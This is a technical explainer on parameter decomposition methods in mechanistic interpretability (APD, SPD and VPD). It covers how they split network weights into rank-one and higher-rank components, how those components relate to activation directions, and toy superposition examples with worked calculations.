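# Parameter components and single activation directions: mechanisms that use several dimensions, span layers or take dense inputs

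## Directions in activations and components in weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting up a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that the network then applies to every input. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the steps by which a network turns its input into its output. Most work in the field studies activations, the temporary numbers a network produces while processing a particular input. Researchers search those numbers for directions that stand for recognisable things. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of the current parameter decomposition methods and claimed that the pieces it looks for are more general than such directions.

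### Activations and their directions

A layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Each list is an activation vector. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes apart a small language model whose main vector, passed from layer to layer, has 768 entries for each token (a word or part of one). Each such vector is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, which is a grid of numbers, and often then applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

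A single neuron, which is one entry of an activation vector, tends to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore moved from studying single neurons to studying directions in activation space, which can span many neurons. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction, and how far the activation vector extends along that direction gives the concept's intensity.

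Networks seem to use more directions than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, named this superposition and studied it in very small networks. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of the others. Measuring the strength of one direction then also picks up a little of those it overlaps with, which is called interference. Superposition relies on sparsity, meaning that each concept is usually zero. Interference then does little harm, because few concepts are active together on any one input and a nonlinearity such as the ReLU can remove the small false readings that remain.

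A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering these overlapping directions. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It has a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and it rewrites each activation vector *a* as a weighted sum:

*a* ≈ f₁(a)·d₁ + f₂(a)·d₂ + f₃(a)·d₃ + …

Training pushes nearly all of the coefficients f to zero on any given input, so a few directions must account for the whole vector. People usually call each dictionary entry a latent. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation as well as describe what passes through. A cross-layer transcoder makes predictions for several later layers.

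These tools have found a great many directions that people can interpret. They also have known weaknesses, and Sharkey and colleagues list quite a few. When researchers put the reconstructions of a dictionary with 16 million latents back into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Some concepts turn out to occupy more than one dimension. And the complaint that matters most here is one of principle: activations go into and come out of the network's mechanisms, so a list of directions in them leaves the mechanisms themselves undescribed. (Several people who build parameter decomposition methods helped to write that review, Sharkey among them, but so did researchers at Anthropic who work on dictionary methods.)

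### A vector over all the weights

Begin with the simplest thing a weight matrix can do. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to. One can write any matrix of rank one as U times V-transpose, UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is UᵢVⱼ. Multiplying an activation vector *a* by this matrix gives

UVᵀa = (V · a) U.

The bracket, V · *a*, is a single number that measures how much of *a* lies along V. The output is that number times U, so the matrix reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U, whatever the input. If V = (1, −1) and U = (2, 1), the activation (5, 3) gives V · *a* = 2 and the output (4, 2). The activation (3, 3) is perpendicular to V, so the output is zero.

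A matrix of rank two is a sum of two such pieces, a matrix of rank three a sum of three, and so on.

Now unroll every weight matrix in the network and lay all the numbers end to end. The result is one very long vector θ with an entry for each weight, 67 million of them in a 67-million-parameter model. A parameter component P is another vector of that same length, possibly with zeros in most places, and the components together add up to the original:

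θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Parameter decomposition can divide a single weight among several components, so a weight of 0.5 might be 0.7 in one component and −0.2 in another. Daniel Filan found this odd when he interviewed Sharkey, a co-author of the 2025 method, in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Sharkey's reason for allowing it is that researchers can't assume in advance which axes a network computes along. If the network does favour individual neurons, the decomposition should reveal that.

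Requiring components to sum to the network's weights is a weak constraint, since one can choose any vectors and add a last one to make up the difference. Components become interesting when the network needs only a few of them on each input, and one can remove the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of its 2026 method, uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example. The weights encode this fact somewhere, and on a prompt unrelated to France, one should be able to subtract that piece of the weights without changing the output. This approach assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in weight space, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. They found that it holds approximately in their toy networks and regard it as an open empirical question for larger ones.

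The simplest parameter component has nonzero entries in only one weight matrix and has rank one there. Such a component can correspond to a single activation direction. If a sparse autoencoder finds a direction V in a layer's activations, and the network has one mechanism devoted to that direction, then the matching component is UVᵀ with the same V. The component also specifies where the result goes, through U. It is part of the network itself, whereas the autoencoder's latent is part of a second network that imitates the first.

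Later methods build all their components from rank-one pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, and allows more of them than the matrix has rows or columns so that it can handle directions in superposition. This uses much less memory than storing a full-length vector for each component. However, each subcomponent is limited to rank one and a single matrix, so a component that has higher rank or spans several matrices must be formed afterwards by grouping subcomponents.

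### Where a component can exceed a direction

In a comparison with sparse autoencoders, Braun and colleagues write that a network may well have mechanisms that each serve one sparse direction, but that a component can also act on a subspace of several dimensions, extend over several layers, or work on inputs that are not sparse. Much of this follows from the definition, because a vector with an entry for every weight can represent a rank-two matrix or have nonzero entries in four layers at once. It does not follow that trained networks contain such mechanisms, or that any method reliably finds them.

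The days of the week are the standard example of a representation that uses several dimensions. Some language models place the seven days on a circle in activation space, in calendar order. Seven directions can describe this circle, but Sharkey told Filan that it is more economical to treat it as one two-dimensional object, particularly if the aim is to understand what the network does with it. Moving from each day to the next is a rotation by a seventh of a turn. A rank-two matrix can perform this rotation, but a rank-one matrix cannot, because it maps all seven points onto a line.

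A rank-two matrix is also the sum of two rank-one matrices, and Braun and colleagues use description length to decide whether to count it as one component or two. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits, and recording how strongly each of its ranks contributed takes another α bits per rank. If the two rank-one pieces are always used together, listing them separately takes 2 log₂C + 2α bits on each input that uses them. Listing them as one component takes log₂C + 2α bits, which saves ten bits per input when C is 1,024. If inputs often use only one of the pieces, merging no longer shortens the description, because each of those inputs needs α bits for both ranks. Calling a component two-dimensional therefore means that its two pieces are generally used together. The circle alone does not establish this, and Braun and colleagues left the identification of multidimensional features to future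 work.

Braun and colleagues illustrate components that span layers by imagining a network with a single mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue. Neurons scattered through several layers might implement it, but a single vector in weight space would still cover them all. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has extracted such a vector from a language model. Some activation methods also span several layers, including cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers together. Braun and colleagues reply that a crosscoder still decomposes the results of the computation, and does not immediately suggest how to decompose whatever produced them. That distinction seems right to me, though it depends more on whether a method decomposes weights or activations than on how many layers it spans.

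Braun and colleagues hand-wired a small network as the example for inputs that are not sparse. It receives a number x between 0 and 5 and four switches, each of which is on in about 5% of cases. Each switch turns on a different wave-shaped function of x. A component that computes one of these functions has to use x, which is present on every input. This is difficult for a sparse autoencoder because a direction for x would always be active, which its training discourages.

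### Two meanings of "not sparse"

In that network, the input x is dense (always present), but the network needs the component for each function only when that function's switch is on. A method that looks for rarely used components could therefore find them.

The situation is different when the network uses the component itself on nearly every input. Sharkey gave Filan the example of a small network with a rotation in the middle that every input must pass through. Every input uses every rank of the rotation, and the correct decomposition would be one component that is always on. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the second layer of a four-layer language model. Two subcomponents there help direct attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, towards recent tokens. The model uses one on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%.

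The method has trouble when several components are always in use, but not much when only one is, because the others are still used on some inputs and not on others. If two mechanisms are always used together, there is no input on which one could be removed and the other kept, so the data doesn't show where one ends and the other begins. According to a remark accompanying the LessWrong post that announced the 2026 paper (both are titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*), the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them at every position of every prompt. In the interview, Sharkey accepted the extreme case, in which a network uses all its mechanisms all the time and the method may not split it at all.

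Filan raised the same worry with the example of a car, whose speedometer and steering wheel both operate whenever it is moving, and asked whether the method would treat them as one part. Sharkey answered that it depends on the function one wants to explain and the situations one examines. They agreed that the method could merge mechanisms on a narrow set of inputs that it would separate on a wider set. Success with the switched functions of x is therefore no evidence that a method can separate components that are always on.

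### What hangs on the choice of unit

Larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad direction with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For instance, separate latents for Mondays and Fridays might replace a single latent for days of the week.

The number of parts found in a layer depends on the size of the dictionary, which makes it hard to claim that a given set of parts is how the model works. A small dictionary may show one part that handles days, while a larger one shows several, even though the network is the same. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter components resist this kind of splitting because they must add up to the network's fixed weights.

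The choice of unit also affects what an explanation can include. Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so finding a cat feature means finding a computation that recognises cats. But the rotation that every input passes through is a step in the algorithm and does not correspond to any property of the input, so it would not naturally belong in a list of features.

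A network may not have one correct set of parts. Sharkey told Filan he was undecided about whether there is a true decomposition to discover, or only a shortest and simplest description that people have reason to prefer. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) likewise note that one must first accept, as a philosophical premise, that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The builder of a toy network usually knows which parts to expect and can compare the results with them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so a claim about how it computes something has to rest on what happens when one removes the supposed parts.

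## How the components are found

Three methods have appeared so far, each built on the one before: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in June 2025 and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in 2026. All three leave the trained network unchanged and train the components separately from it. A program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the current components fall short, then adjusts them slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The terms in the loss and the shape a component may take determine whether training can produce a component that has several dimensions or spans several layers.

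### APD: components as long as the network

Braun and colleagues trained full-length components, which can have any rank and include weights from any layer. They kept the biases, the constants a layer adds to its output, together as one extra component that is always on. The loss has three terms, the simplest of which is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. This term brings the sum closer to the weights but never makes them exactly equal.

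Another term requires a few components to suffice on each input. The direct check would be to run the network with every possible combination of components removed, which for only 20 components already means about a million runs per input. APD estimates the effect of each removal from gradients instead. The gradient ∂f_o/∂θ_i is the rate at which the output number f_o changes as weight i changes. Multiplying it by the component's entry for that weight, and adding up over all the weights, approximates how much f_o would change if one took the component away. APD then combines all d output numbers into one attribution per component:

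A_c(x) = √( (1/d) · Σ_o ( Σ_i ∂f_o/∂θ_i · P_{c,i} )² )

The program picks the k components with the largest attributions, adds those components together, and runs the network a second time with only that sum as its weights. The loss term is the gap between this output and the original one. Only the chosen components took part in the second run, so training makes them better at reproducing the output, which tends to raise their attributions on similar inputs. In practice, APD picks the top components over a whole batch of inputs, so an input that needs three components can have three while another gets none.

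Matching the output may not be enough, because a set of components could reach the right answer by a different calculation. For some networks, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the second run to match some of the activations inside the network. But if a network works in superposition, idle components add a little noise to its inner activations, and a component set that matched these too closely would reproduce noise that the network filters out. Braun and colleagues had no principled way to decide how closely to match the inner activations.

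The last term keeps components simple, which for APD means low rank. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose directions are perpendicular to one another, each with a strength known as its singular value, and the rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't lower it directly. APD uses a smooth stand-in, the Schatten norm, which adds up the singular values λ after raising them to a power p below one:

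L_simplicity = Σ_c Σ_l Σ_m |λ_{c,l,m}|^p, over the components c chosen for that input, the weight matrices l and the singular values m.

With p = ½, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 costs 1, while a matrix with singular values ½ and ½ costs about 1.41. Training therefore tends to concentrate a component's strength in a few directions and let the others die out. The whole loss is

L_APD = L_faithfulness + β · L_minimality + α · L_simplicity,

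where the analyst chooses β and α.

The method can handle components that have several ranks or span several layers without modification. Inputs that are always present are also no problem in principle, because attribution depends on whether removing the component would change the output, not on whether the component receives input. However, the method is slightly biased towards single layers. The simplicity term adds up the ranks of each matrix, so a computation spread over three layers may count as rank three, while the same computation in one layer would count as rank one. Braun and colleagues consider this a flaw because they want parts of the learned algorithm rather than of the architecture, but they had no measure of simplicity that ignores layers.

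APD's generality requires a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the network itself. The number of mechanisms might also grow with the network's size, so in the worst case memory grows with the square of the number of weights. Choosing k was an even bigger problem, because it amounts to guessing in advance how many mechanisms an input uses, which nobody knows for a real network. In one toy network, using an average of 1.28 components per input left some functions split among several components, while an average of 1 gave more components that each did two jobs. Gradients can also be a poor measure of how much a component matters. Attention uses a function called softmax to turn scores into proportions, and when one proportion is already close to 1, small changes in the scores have little effect, so the gradient is near zero even for a component whose complete removal would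 change the answer. Braun and colleagues judged APD suitable only for toy models.

### SPD: rank-one pieces and random masks

In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) kept the requirement that the pieces add up to the weights, with the same squared-error term, and replaced most of the rest. Each rank-one subcomponent consists of two vectors, U and V, which saves memory. In the language model later decomposed with VPD, the 24 decomposed matrices hold about 28 million weights, and the decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents. Storing these as pairs of vectors takes about 121 million numbers, compared with about 1.1 trillion if each were stored as a vector with one entry for every weight.

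SPD also drops k and the gradient attributions. In their place it gives each subcomponent a causal importance g on each input, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the subcomponent has to stay. If g is 1, nothing may go. If g is 0, one can remove all of it or any part of it. At 0.95, one can shave off up to five per cent. To test a proposed set of importances, the program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

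m = g + (1 − g) · r,

which lies somewhere between g and 1. The masked pieces make up a new weight matrix,

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_C U_C V_Cᵀ,

and the network with W′ in place of W should still give the original output. Nobody can try every combination of masks, but over a long training run the random draws cover a great many of them, and a single draw per step turned out to be enough. Because masking the whole network at once gives a noisy signal, SPD repeats the test with only one matrix masked at a time.

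On their own these tests would be easy to pass by setting every g to 1, since then nothing is ever removed. SPD therefore adds a penalty on the importances:

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ · L_random + β₂ · L_one-matrix + β₃ · Σ g^p,

where the sum in the last term runs over all subcomponents. The penalty pushes each g towards zero, and the reconstruction terms hold it up wherever removal does damage.

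This definition of importance differs a little from the everyday idea of a cause. If either of two subcomponents could do a job alone, removing one doesn't change the output, but the masks will sometimes remove both, so at least one must have a high importance. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of networks that repair themselves after damage, where a subcomponent can be causally important for an output that would have survived its loss. Two subcomponents that cancel each other exactly also both count as important, because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not.

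Measuring g on every input would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict it. The network's only input is the number V · *a* (how strongly the subcomponent reads the current activation). Its last step is a hard sigmoid, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so that importances can reach exactly 0 or 1.

SPD proved much easier to train than APD. It is less sensitive to its penalty weight β₃ than APD was to k, because even a small penalty should reduce the importance of a subcomponent that does nothing on an input. Nearly every subcomponent also receives a gradient on nearly every input, so one that the predictor has wrongly switched off can recover, whereas APD's second run updated only the top k components. SPD also drops the Schatten norm, which shrank APD's components. This conflicted with faithfulness, because components that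 are too small no longer add up to the network's weights.

The drawback is that training itself no longer produces components that span several ranks or layers. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the pieces by eye in their toy networks, where they knew which ones belonged together. They also note that the importance penalty still favours mechanisms within a single matrix, because a mechanism spread over several matrices is penalised once for each piece.

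When a subcomponent reads a dense input, one that is always present, V · *a* is nearly always nonzero, and its value may not show whether the network will use the result. In the hand-wired network where switches turn functions of x on and off, a neuron receives both x and its switch, so a predictor given only one number mixing the two has to infer the switch's state from it. APD avoided this problem because its attributions depend on everything downstream. Bushnaq and colleagues raised the related concern that recognising an unneeded subcomponent might require information from later layers, and they suggested predictors that use more information.

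In the autumn of 2025, two independent researchers, Christensen and Smith, extended SPD from toy tasks towards language models by adding a predictor suited to sequences and a new loss term (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer trained to continue repeated patterns. They also found subcomponents in GPT-2 small, a small, old language model from OpenAI, that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. Their work covered only part of GPT-2. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also object that nobody had checked how such decompositions hold up when someone chooses masks to make them fail.

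### VPD: an adversary, a frequency penalty and a remainder

Random masks test the average case, so they can miss specific removals that change the output much more. Suppose that 1,000 subcomponents are judged unneeded on some input, but half of them each push an output number up by one unit and the other half each push it down by one, so together they cancel. Random masks typically move the output by about 9 units, while removing exactly the downward half moves it by 500.

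When Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) trained a language model's decomposition on random masks alone, they found masks of this kind that made its predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore adds an adversary to the training, a second optimiser that adjusts the numbers r to make the reconstruction as bad as possible while the subcomponents and the importances train to make it good. The importances limit how far the adversary can change each mask, and a subcomponent with g = 1 has a mask of 1 whatever r is. The adversary takes three steps for each training step, and the program clips r to the range 0 to 1 after each one.

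An unlimited adversary would be too strict. In a network that uses superposition, the idle circuits all contribute a little noise of random sign, and the 1,000 cancelling subcomponents could be just this noise. The adversary could line up the noise on any single input, making harmless circuits look essential. Bushnaq and colleagues want it to find systematic faults, where one choice of masks spoils the output on many inputs. In training they let the adversary's numbers persist from one batch of text to the next, so it can't tune them to one passage, and in evaluation they make it use the same numbers for every text in a batch. Half of the reconstruction loss still comes from random masks. These mainly stop training from stalling early on, and they also keep it from handling the adversary's worst cases at the expense of ordinary performance.

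VPD's masks differ from token to token, so the network effectively runs with different weights at each position in the text. SPD masks one matrix at a time, which requires a separate run for every matrix. To avoid this, VPD masks a random selection of matrices, from one to all 24.

The frequency penalty addresses a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. A rank-one subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs, for instance one when V · *a* is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. The importance penalty gives no reason to separate the jobs. If each comes up at 100 positions and they never coincide, one shared subcomponent is important 200 times, and two separate ones are important 100 times each, which comes to the same total. VPD adds a term that grows slightly faster than the count. For a subcomponent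 whose importances (raised to the power p) sum to S over a batch, it is

S · log₂(1 + S).

The penalty is now 200 · log₂ 201, about 1,530, for the shared subcomponent and 2 · 100 · log₂ 101, about 1,332, for the two separate ones together, so splitting lowers it. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the term by arguing from information theory that pieces that matter more often must be specified more precisely to keep the total error down. But they say they arrived at its form largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best one.

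This penalty is largest for subcomponents that are always in use, but it shouldn't cause them to be split unnecessarily. Splitting one into two halves that are both always needed doubles the importance penalty and roughly doubles the frequency penalty. A split can lower the total penalty only if each half can be absent on some inputs without harm, which the random and adversarial masks test.

The remainder deals with faithfulness. In APD and SPD the sum of the pieces only came close to the weights. VPD defines, for each matrix,

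Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ),

and counts Δ as one more piece, so the total is exact by definition. Such a leftover could easily become a hiding place, since it can have any rank and nobody interprets it. VPD fixes its causal importance at zero. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a follow-up that proposes a more scalable method, sets it out, the mask on the remainder may take any value from 0 to 1 on any input. If a mechanism the network needs were sitting in Δ, removing it would damage the output and raise the loss. A further term keeps Δ small. In the finished decomposition, leaving Δ out and keeping everything else raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72.

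With the weights used on the language model, the whole loss is

L_VPD = 0.5 · L_adversarial + 0.5 · L_random + 0.0002 · L_importance + 0.0001 · L_frequency + 10⁷ · L_remainder.

The reconstruction terms use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In both penalties on g, the power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Early on, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, which makes training easy. By the end it adds about 0.4, so intermediate values are penalised heavily and importances move towards 0 or 1.

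For dense inputs, VPD's biggest change may be that it replaces SPD's thousands of tiny predictors with one transformer, which reads the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position in the text and returns all the importances together. A subcomponent that reads an ever-present quantity can now get its importance from a switch elsewhere in the network. The predictor's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. An encoder like that would be suspect in a sparse autoencoder, because it might work out things the network itself never represents. According to the 2025 paper, parameter decomposition is less exposed to this problem, because the predictor only selects which pieces can be removed, and the network's own layers still have to produce the answer with what is left. A powerful predictor could still pick out a memorised piece for each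 input, and the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination is meant to prevent this.

VPD doesn't recover wide components during training, and in one respect it makes them harder to find. Suppose a rank-two mechanism has two pieces that write +3 and −3 along the same direction whenever the mechanism is idle. These contributions cancel, so if the mechanism were a single component, it could be removed on those inputs. But VPD masks the pieces independently, so the adversary can delete one and keep the other, and both are rated important on inputs where the mechanism does nothing. Joining the pieces after training doesn't correct their importances. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test stricter than necessary, but don't know whether the extra strictness matters much in practice. They suggest that a future method might group the pieces during training.

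They also corrected an error in which SPD, with a strong importance penalty, split a rank-50 component of a toy network into too many pieces. Most of the excess splitting came from a technical shortcut that let masks fall slightly below zero, and removing the shortcut largely fixed it.

VPD still needs a good deal of tuning. Its training guide lists six settings that usually have to change for a new model. The importance weight and the two learning rates, one for the network pieces and one for the adversary, take the most work.

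### When two pieces count as one

After SPD or VPD, the subcomponents still have to be grouped into components. The grouping rule comes from the description lengths that Braun and colleagues used to motivate APD, where naming one of C components takes log₂C bits and each of its ranks takes another α bits. A joined component counts as active whenever either of its pieces is, and its description then includes α bits for each of the two ranks.

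Take two rank-one pieces. Let n₂ be the number of inputs that use both and n₁ the number that use exactly one. Kept separate, they cost

n₂ · 2(log₂C + α) + n₁ · (log₂C + α) bits.

Joined, they cost

(n₂ + n₁) · (log₂C + 2α) bits.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves n₂ · log₂C − n₁ · α. Every input that uses both pieces saves one name, and every input that uses only one pays for a rank it doesn't need. Joining therefore shortens the description when

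n₂ · log₂C > n₁ · α.

(This ignores the fact that joining reduces C by one, which hardly matters in a large dictionary.)

With C = 1,024, a name takes 10 bits. Suppose α is 8, 90 inputs use both pieces, and 10 use only one. Separate coding takes 90 · 36 + 10 · 18 = 3,420 bits. Joint coding takes 100 · 26 = 2,600 bits, so joining saves 820. With these counts, separate coding would take fewer bits only if α exceeded 90. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) give the same condition for two pieces that are in use equally often: joining saves bits when α is below ½ · log₂C · q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that one piece is in use given that the other is.

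The rule joins two pieces when more than α/(α + log₂C) of the inputs that use either piece use both. For α = 8 and C = 1,024, this threshold is 44%, so two pieces can become one component even if they are used separately more often than together.

A small piece can join a high-rank component only if inputs hardly ever use the piece without the component. After groups of rank R₁ and R₂ join, an input that uses only the first group also activates R₂ ranks it doesn't need, and an input that uses only the second also activates R₁. Suppose a rank-1 piece joins a component of rank 49, again with α at 8. Each input that uses both takes 10 fewer bits, as before. Each input that uses only the large component takes 8 more bits, and each input that uses only the small piece takes 392 more.

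The value of α controls how finely the network is divided into components. As α grows, the overlap required for merging approaches 100%, and in the limit every component has rank one. At α = 0, idle ranks carry no penalty, and everything merges into a single component, the network's original weight vector. Between these extremes, the number of components and their ranks depend partly on the analyst's choice of α. Braun and colleagues introduced α as the number of bits needed to record an attribution, which seems like something one could determine. In the 2026 paper, it expresses how much the analyst values having little to inspect on any one input relative to reusing the same components across the whole dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully because they found the separate subcomponents readable enough for most of their analyses.

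The size of the dictionary also affects whether two pieces join. Two pieces that are both in use on 40% of the inputs that use either would stay separate at α = 8 with 1,024 components. With about a million components, naming one takes 20 bits, and the overlap needed to join two pieces falls to 29%. The same two pieces then join, even though the network uses them as before. A claim that a mechanism has rank two therefore needs to include α and the number of components, C, unless the overlap is so nearly complete that no reasonable setting would separate the pieces.

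Two pieces that are always on overlap completely, so n₁ is zero and the rule joins them at any finite α, whether or not they are related.

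## Five features in two dimensions, with and without an identity map

In the easiest case for parameter decomposition, each mechanism serves exactly one activation direction. The toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues introduced is such a case. It takes in five numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to give the five back:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x is the list of five inputs, W is a matrix with two rows and five columns, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b holds one constant for each output. Each input, or feature, is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. All five are therefore zero in 77% of lists, exactly one is nonzero in 20%, and two or more are nonzero in about 2%.

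Column *c* of W is the direction that stands for feature *c* in the two-dimensional middle layer. After training, the five columns often form a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Suppose the columns have length one and only the first feature is on, with a value of 1. The middle layer then holds the first column, and Wᵀ measures how far that vector extends along each of the five. The readings are 1 for the feature itself, 0.31 for each neighbour, and −0.81 for each of the two on the far side. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative constant in b can remove the 0.31s. (That constant also lowers the correct reading, which slightly longer columns can partly make up for.)

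### One mechanism per column

When feature *c* is the only one on, the other four columns do nothing useful. Deleting them from W changes nothing, because the network multiplies them by zero. Deleting them from Wᵀ removes only false readings that the constant and the ReLU would have removed anyway. Braun and colleagues therefore take the true mechanisms to be five matrices, each of which is a copy of W with every column but one set to zero:

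Z_c = W_c e_cᵀ,

where W_c is column *c* and e_c is a list with a 1 in position *c* and zeros elsewhere. Each of these matrices has rank one, and together they add up to W. (Strictly, each mechanism also includes its own entry of b.)

The mechanism reads feature *c* and writes the direction W_c in the first half of the network, then reads W_c and writes output *c* in the second half. A sparse autoencoder on the middle layer would be trained to find the same five directions, so here the component and the direction coincide.

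Singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular rank-one pieces and underlies APD's simplicity term, can't find these mechanisms because a plane has at most two perpendicular directions. For a regular pentagon with columns of length one, both singular values are about 1.58, so the choice of those two directions is arbitrary. Braun and colleagues point out that non-negative matrix factorisation, another common method, can't produce more than two pieces either.

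The five mechanisms are all perpendicular to one another in weight space, although their five directions in the plane cannot be. Each of W's ten weights belongs to a single column, so no two mechanisms share a weight. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, observe that this separation makes the model unrealistic. Its features are in superposition but its mechanisms are not, and a large network that kept its mechanisms this separate would have room for far fewer of them than one whose mechanisms overlapped.

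### How well the methods recover them

Braun and colleagues scored their results with two measures, which Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reused for SPD. For each column of W, one finds the component whose corresponding column points most nearly the same way and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means that the directions match exactly. The other measure divides the length of the component's column by the length of the original. Averaged over all columns, and with a larger network of 40 features in 10 dimensions alongside, the scores are:

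| Network | APD, cosine | APD, length ratio | SPD, cosine | SPD, length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods recover the directions accurately; a cosine of 0.998 is an error of less than four degrees. APD's columns are about a tenth too short in the small network. Its components still add up to W, so the missing part of each column must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that the cause is the heavy interference in such a small network, because components that learn to reproduce this noise pick up small amounts of one another's mechanisms.

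APD was also brittle here. To get the five-feature result, Braun and colleagues had to compute attributions from the components instead of the original network, a change that didn't help in other settings. SPD reached the same solution from different random starting points. On the small network, it started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

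These scores don't measure whether the method has separated anything. If W were left whole as a single component, all its columns would match and it would score a perfect 1 on both measures. In the five-feature network, SPD can't get perfect scores this way. Each of its subcomponents is a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all parallel, while W's columns point to the corners of a pentagon and no two are parallel, so five perfect matches require five different subcomponents. APD's components can have higher rank, so the evidence for separation there is the published plot, in which each component has only one column of noticeable size.

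### A layer that every feature passes through

Bushnaq and colleagues then put an identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged, into the middle of the network:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b).

For the same W and b, the output is the same as before. But the network now has an extra layer, and a decomposition has to account for its weights.

SPD again found one subcomponent for each of the five columns of W, with a cosine of 1.000 and a length ratio of 0.992. For the identity matrix, it found only two subcomponents, which add up to the matrix, and the spare ones were negligibly small. Two is the minimum because each subcomponent has rank one and the matrix has rank two. SPD did equally well on W in the larger network, with a cosine of 1.000 and a length ratio of 1.031, and used ten subcomponents for the ten-dimensional identity.

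Bushnaq and colleagues expected the network to need both pieces of the identity on almost every input, though they published no importance values for the pieces. This can't be true of the 77% of inputs on which every feature is zero, because the middle layer is then zero and both pieces output zero. On the other inputs, the geometry largely supports their expectation. When one feature is on, a piece UVᵀ contributes nothing only if V is perpendicular to that feature's column. In a plane, V can be perpendicular to at most one of the pentagon's five columns, so the network needs each piece for at least four of the five features, and both pieces for at least three.

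If the five features are equally common, both pieces are in use on at least 60% of the inputs with one feature on. The joining rule merges two pieces at 44% overlap when α is 8 and C is 1,024, so it merges these into a single rank-two component, the identity matrix.

Braun and colleagues had predicted this result in a thought experiment. If a hidden layer applies a linear map in *d* dimensions, they argued, the losses are lowest when one *d*-dimensional component performs the whole map, and extra components can't improve on that because the total would no longer match the weights. But Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD, Braun and colleagues' own method, did not find the true mechanisms in the network with the identity, though they give no figures. This is a little awkward because APD's components can have rank two, while SPD's pieces have to be joined afterwards.

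### Why five pieces don't work

It might seem more natural to split the identity into five pieces, one for each feature, so that each input needs only one. Let w₁ to w₅ be the five unit vectors of the pentagon. The matrix wwᵀ measures how much of its input lies along w and writes that amount back along w, so w₁w₁ᵀ returns w₁ unchanged. Adding up all five gives

w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ + w₄w₄ᵀ + w₅w₅ᵀ = 2.5 · I.

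We can check this entry by entry. If w₁ points along the first axis, the top left entries are the squared cosines of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, which are 1, 0.10, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.10. These add up to 2.5, as do the bottom right entries, and the off-diagonal entries add up to zero.

The pieces add up to the identity only if each is multiplied by 0.4. The first piece then maps w₁ to 0.4 · w₁. The other four supply the missing 0.6 · w₁, most of it from the two vectors on the far side of the pentagon, because wwᵀ is the same for w and −w. Reproducing any input therefore takes all five pieces, even though two would have been enough.

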